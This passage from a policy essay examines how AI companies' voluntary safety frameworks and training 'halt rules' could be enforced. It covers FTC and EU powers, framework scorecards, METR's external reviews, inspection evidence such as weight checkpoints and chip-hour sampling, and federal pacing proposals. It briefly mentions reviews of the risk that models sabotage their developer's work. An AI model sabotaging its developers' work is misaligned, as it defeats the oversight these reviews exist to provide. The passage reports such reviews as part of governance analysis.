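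The European Commission could fine a company with $50 billion in turnover up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. It can also test a model itself and require the company to restrict or recall it. These powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them. They are also tied to the European market, so an American company that kept a dangerous model for its own researchers might fall largely outside them until it prepared a release. This is a problem because some of the worst risks the frameworks cover come from internal use.

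### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

No US federal law requires a safety framework, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long used that power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are public promises similar to safety frameworks.

The FTC opened its inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30 (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). On October 14 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The demands were more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The marketing materials matter because, to show deception, the agency has to compare what a company told people with what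 it did.

Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The FTC would face several obstacles in punishing a company for breaking a halt rule. A statement is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices, and few people subscribe to a chatbot because of a clause about training. The case might be stronger for business customers, particularly if a company had advertised its framework to them. The agency also normally obtains an order against a first offender and seeks penalties only if the company breaks the order. Like California, the FTC can enforce only what a company has promised, so both give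 companies a reason to promise less.

The inquiry also has political risks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI body. Anthropic warned investors that it would face a disproportionate share of government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm that warning. A company that feels singled out by the agency may become less willing to disclose its failures, which would make halt rules harder to check.

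### Scores for the frameworks

Since the laws mostly let companies decide what their frameworks contain, researchers have tried grading the frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators, and grades from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell.

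*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) provides the most detailed results. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how they identify, analyse and treat risks and govern that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

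Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, specified the capability at which it would pause development, or included a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had listed.

The scores use a standard drawn from mature industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company is 35% safe. Some of the standard's demands, such as numerical risk estimates, may be more than anyone can honestly supply for AI. The 52% figure is more informative because it separates the practices that some company has already managed from those that none has. Copying existing practices could have closed about a quarter of the gap between the best framework and a perfect score, and a company could do that in a few weeks.

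The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly, on their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Expert reviewers assign the grades based on public evidence and companies' survey answers, so the index can reflect a late safety report or a broken promise. It also relies more on the reviewers' opinions.

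Both sets of results predate the rewritten frameworks of 2026. They show a further weakness of scoring, because a company can raise its score by editing a document and lose nothing if it later ignores what it wrote.

### Reviews from outside the company

A reviewer who examines a company's evidence about a particular model can go further. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best example so far. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not accept all of the reasoning. METR was more critical of the AI research section of the February 2026 report, then agreed with Anthropic again about the July models. It is useful to have a reviewer that sometimes disagrees, and Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish its reviews.

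Such reviews mainly check an argument. METR could judge the evidence Anthropic supplied, but could not easily have discovered a test result or training run that the company had left out.

Another concern is that companies usually choose and pay their own reviewers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law that would make outside evaluation compulsory. Developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from picking the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assigning evaluators would do more to prevent leniency than rating them, because an evaluator that depends on being chosen again has a reason to be lenient even if its rating is public.

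The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

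*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and that its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps". Auditors could make a real difference if a company listed its halt rule among the controls they check, but nothing obliges it to do so, and their reports go to the company's own directors.

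### What an inspector would have to see

To confirm that a company had kept a halt rule, an outsider would have to establish facts that companies now report about themselves.

| Fact to confirm | Evidence the outsider would need | What could still deceive them |
|---|---|---|
| A model crossed the alert threshold on a certain date | The cut-off, fixed before the test; all results, with the number of attempts; a chance to rerun the test on the same version | The company tested a weaker version and kept the stronger one out of sight |
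| Training stopped | Records of every large job, dated copies of the model, and chip use at all data centres and cloud providers | The run continued at an unlisted site or under another project's name |
| The safeguard was ready when training resumed | The standard, dated before the halt, and results from outside testers | The company lowered the standard during the halt |

During a long run, engineers save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals so that a crash does not destroy the work. These copies are especially useful for checking whether a run was paused. If a run stopped on September 20 and resumed on October 1, there should be no new copies between those dates, and the first copy after the pause should have about as much training as the last copy before it.

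Electricity use is weaker evidence of a halt. A data centre that uses almost no power has certainly stopped training, but a company can also stop training one model and use the chips for another, with little change in power use, so an inspector needs to know which jobs the chips are running.

An inspector can check for a forbidden run without examining every job. Suppose the run takes up 5% of a company's chip-hours. An inspector who checks 60 chip-hours at random has a 95% chance of finding it. If the run takes up only 1%, that chance falls to 45%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 checks. Large runs are the hardest to hide and usually matter most. These odds depend on a complete list of the company's sites, so an inspector should also compare the list with the company's chip purchases and cloud contracts.

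Evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's could see most of this evidence, and they would hear about a halt from the engineers who had to carry it out. But their access is of limited use to the public unless they can publish findings the company dislikes without the company ending the arrangement. A sensible minimum would be a right to report such findings to a regulator.

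Regulators may want evaluators' records too. The FTC planned to request information from METR as well as from the developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Such requests could help the agency find out what happened, but they could also make companies more careful about what they let evaluators see, unless the law protects that access.

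### Proposals to replace the voluntary rule

Some employees of AI companies want governments to take over part of the decision. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, such as ways for countries and companies to verify each other's conduct, more than a slowdown on any particular date. Seeking these means first is sensible because, in the two-company game, a joint hold is much easier to sustain when each company can see that the other has stopped.

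In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. On November 30 he outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under this plan, the government could block a training run it considered too risky.

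That power would address the main weaknesses of a voluntary halt rule. The company that loses money by stopping would no longer be the only judge of whether to stop, and a blocked company would know that its domestic rivals faced the same regulator. But the government would need staff who understood an unfinished model well enough to overrule the people training it. They would have to decide in days, because taking six months over each decision would impose a pause on every company. They would also have to be willing to refuse, because an agency that never did would only give companies an excuse to continue.

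The speed limit would instead require a company with a much stronger model than before to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, notes the gap between this and Anthropic's own voluntary wait of 14 days. The wait would begin without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous, which avoids the ambiguous test results that made Anthropic's thresholds so hard to apply. An inspector could also check a fixed number of days far more easily than a finding that the risk is acceptable.

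A fixed wait would also be too short for some safeguards. Ninety days is enough for thorough testing and new misuse filters, but not for a security upgrade that takes a year, so the wait could supplement a halt rule but not replace it. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Companies would also argue over which models count as "much stronger". If the law used training computation to decide, it would repeat California's mistake.

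Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A blueprint that another developer proposed in June would instead write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same matters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would spare companies from following several sets of rules, and it would also make a $1 million fine and a self-written framework the national ceiling.

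The prospects for Amodei's plan are uncertain. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have called for a bill but may meet resistance from the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the reception outside Anthropic was chilly.

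### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for the November plan. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asked who would benefit most from the rules.

Audits, risk reports and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same at a large company as at a small one. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion. A challenger may therefore be unable to afford to comply with rules that the market leader can. The leader's staff also know the technology best, so officials are likely to turn to them for the definitions used in the rules.

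The laws passed so far exempt smaller developers, and a federal law could do the same. That protects start-ups but not the companies just above the cut-off, which are the most plausible challengers to the leading developers. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises would help those companies.

The proposal's details are a stronger reply to the charge that Anthropic only wants to hold back its rivals, because a company with that aim would probably have chosen different provisions. An established company would benefit especially from a rule that complying with the law protects it from lawsuits, and from a ban on stricter state laws. Amodei opposes the first and would allow at most a narrow version of the second, and Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on both. The waiting period would also fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including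 Anthropic.

Regulatory capture could still happen later, when officials write the detailed rules. If Anthropic's idea of a good risk report became the legal standard, its rivals would have to copy a format that Anthropic's staff already knew how to fill in. Critics also worry that the company will weaken regulation. The organisers of the November statement against Anthropic accused it of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and California's penalty did fall by nine-tenths before SB 53 passed. Both kinds of influence are easier to spot if lawmakers publish the changes companies request to a bill, and if the regulator can afford technical staff who do not depend on the industry for their next job.
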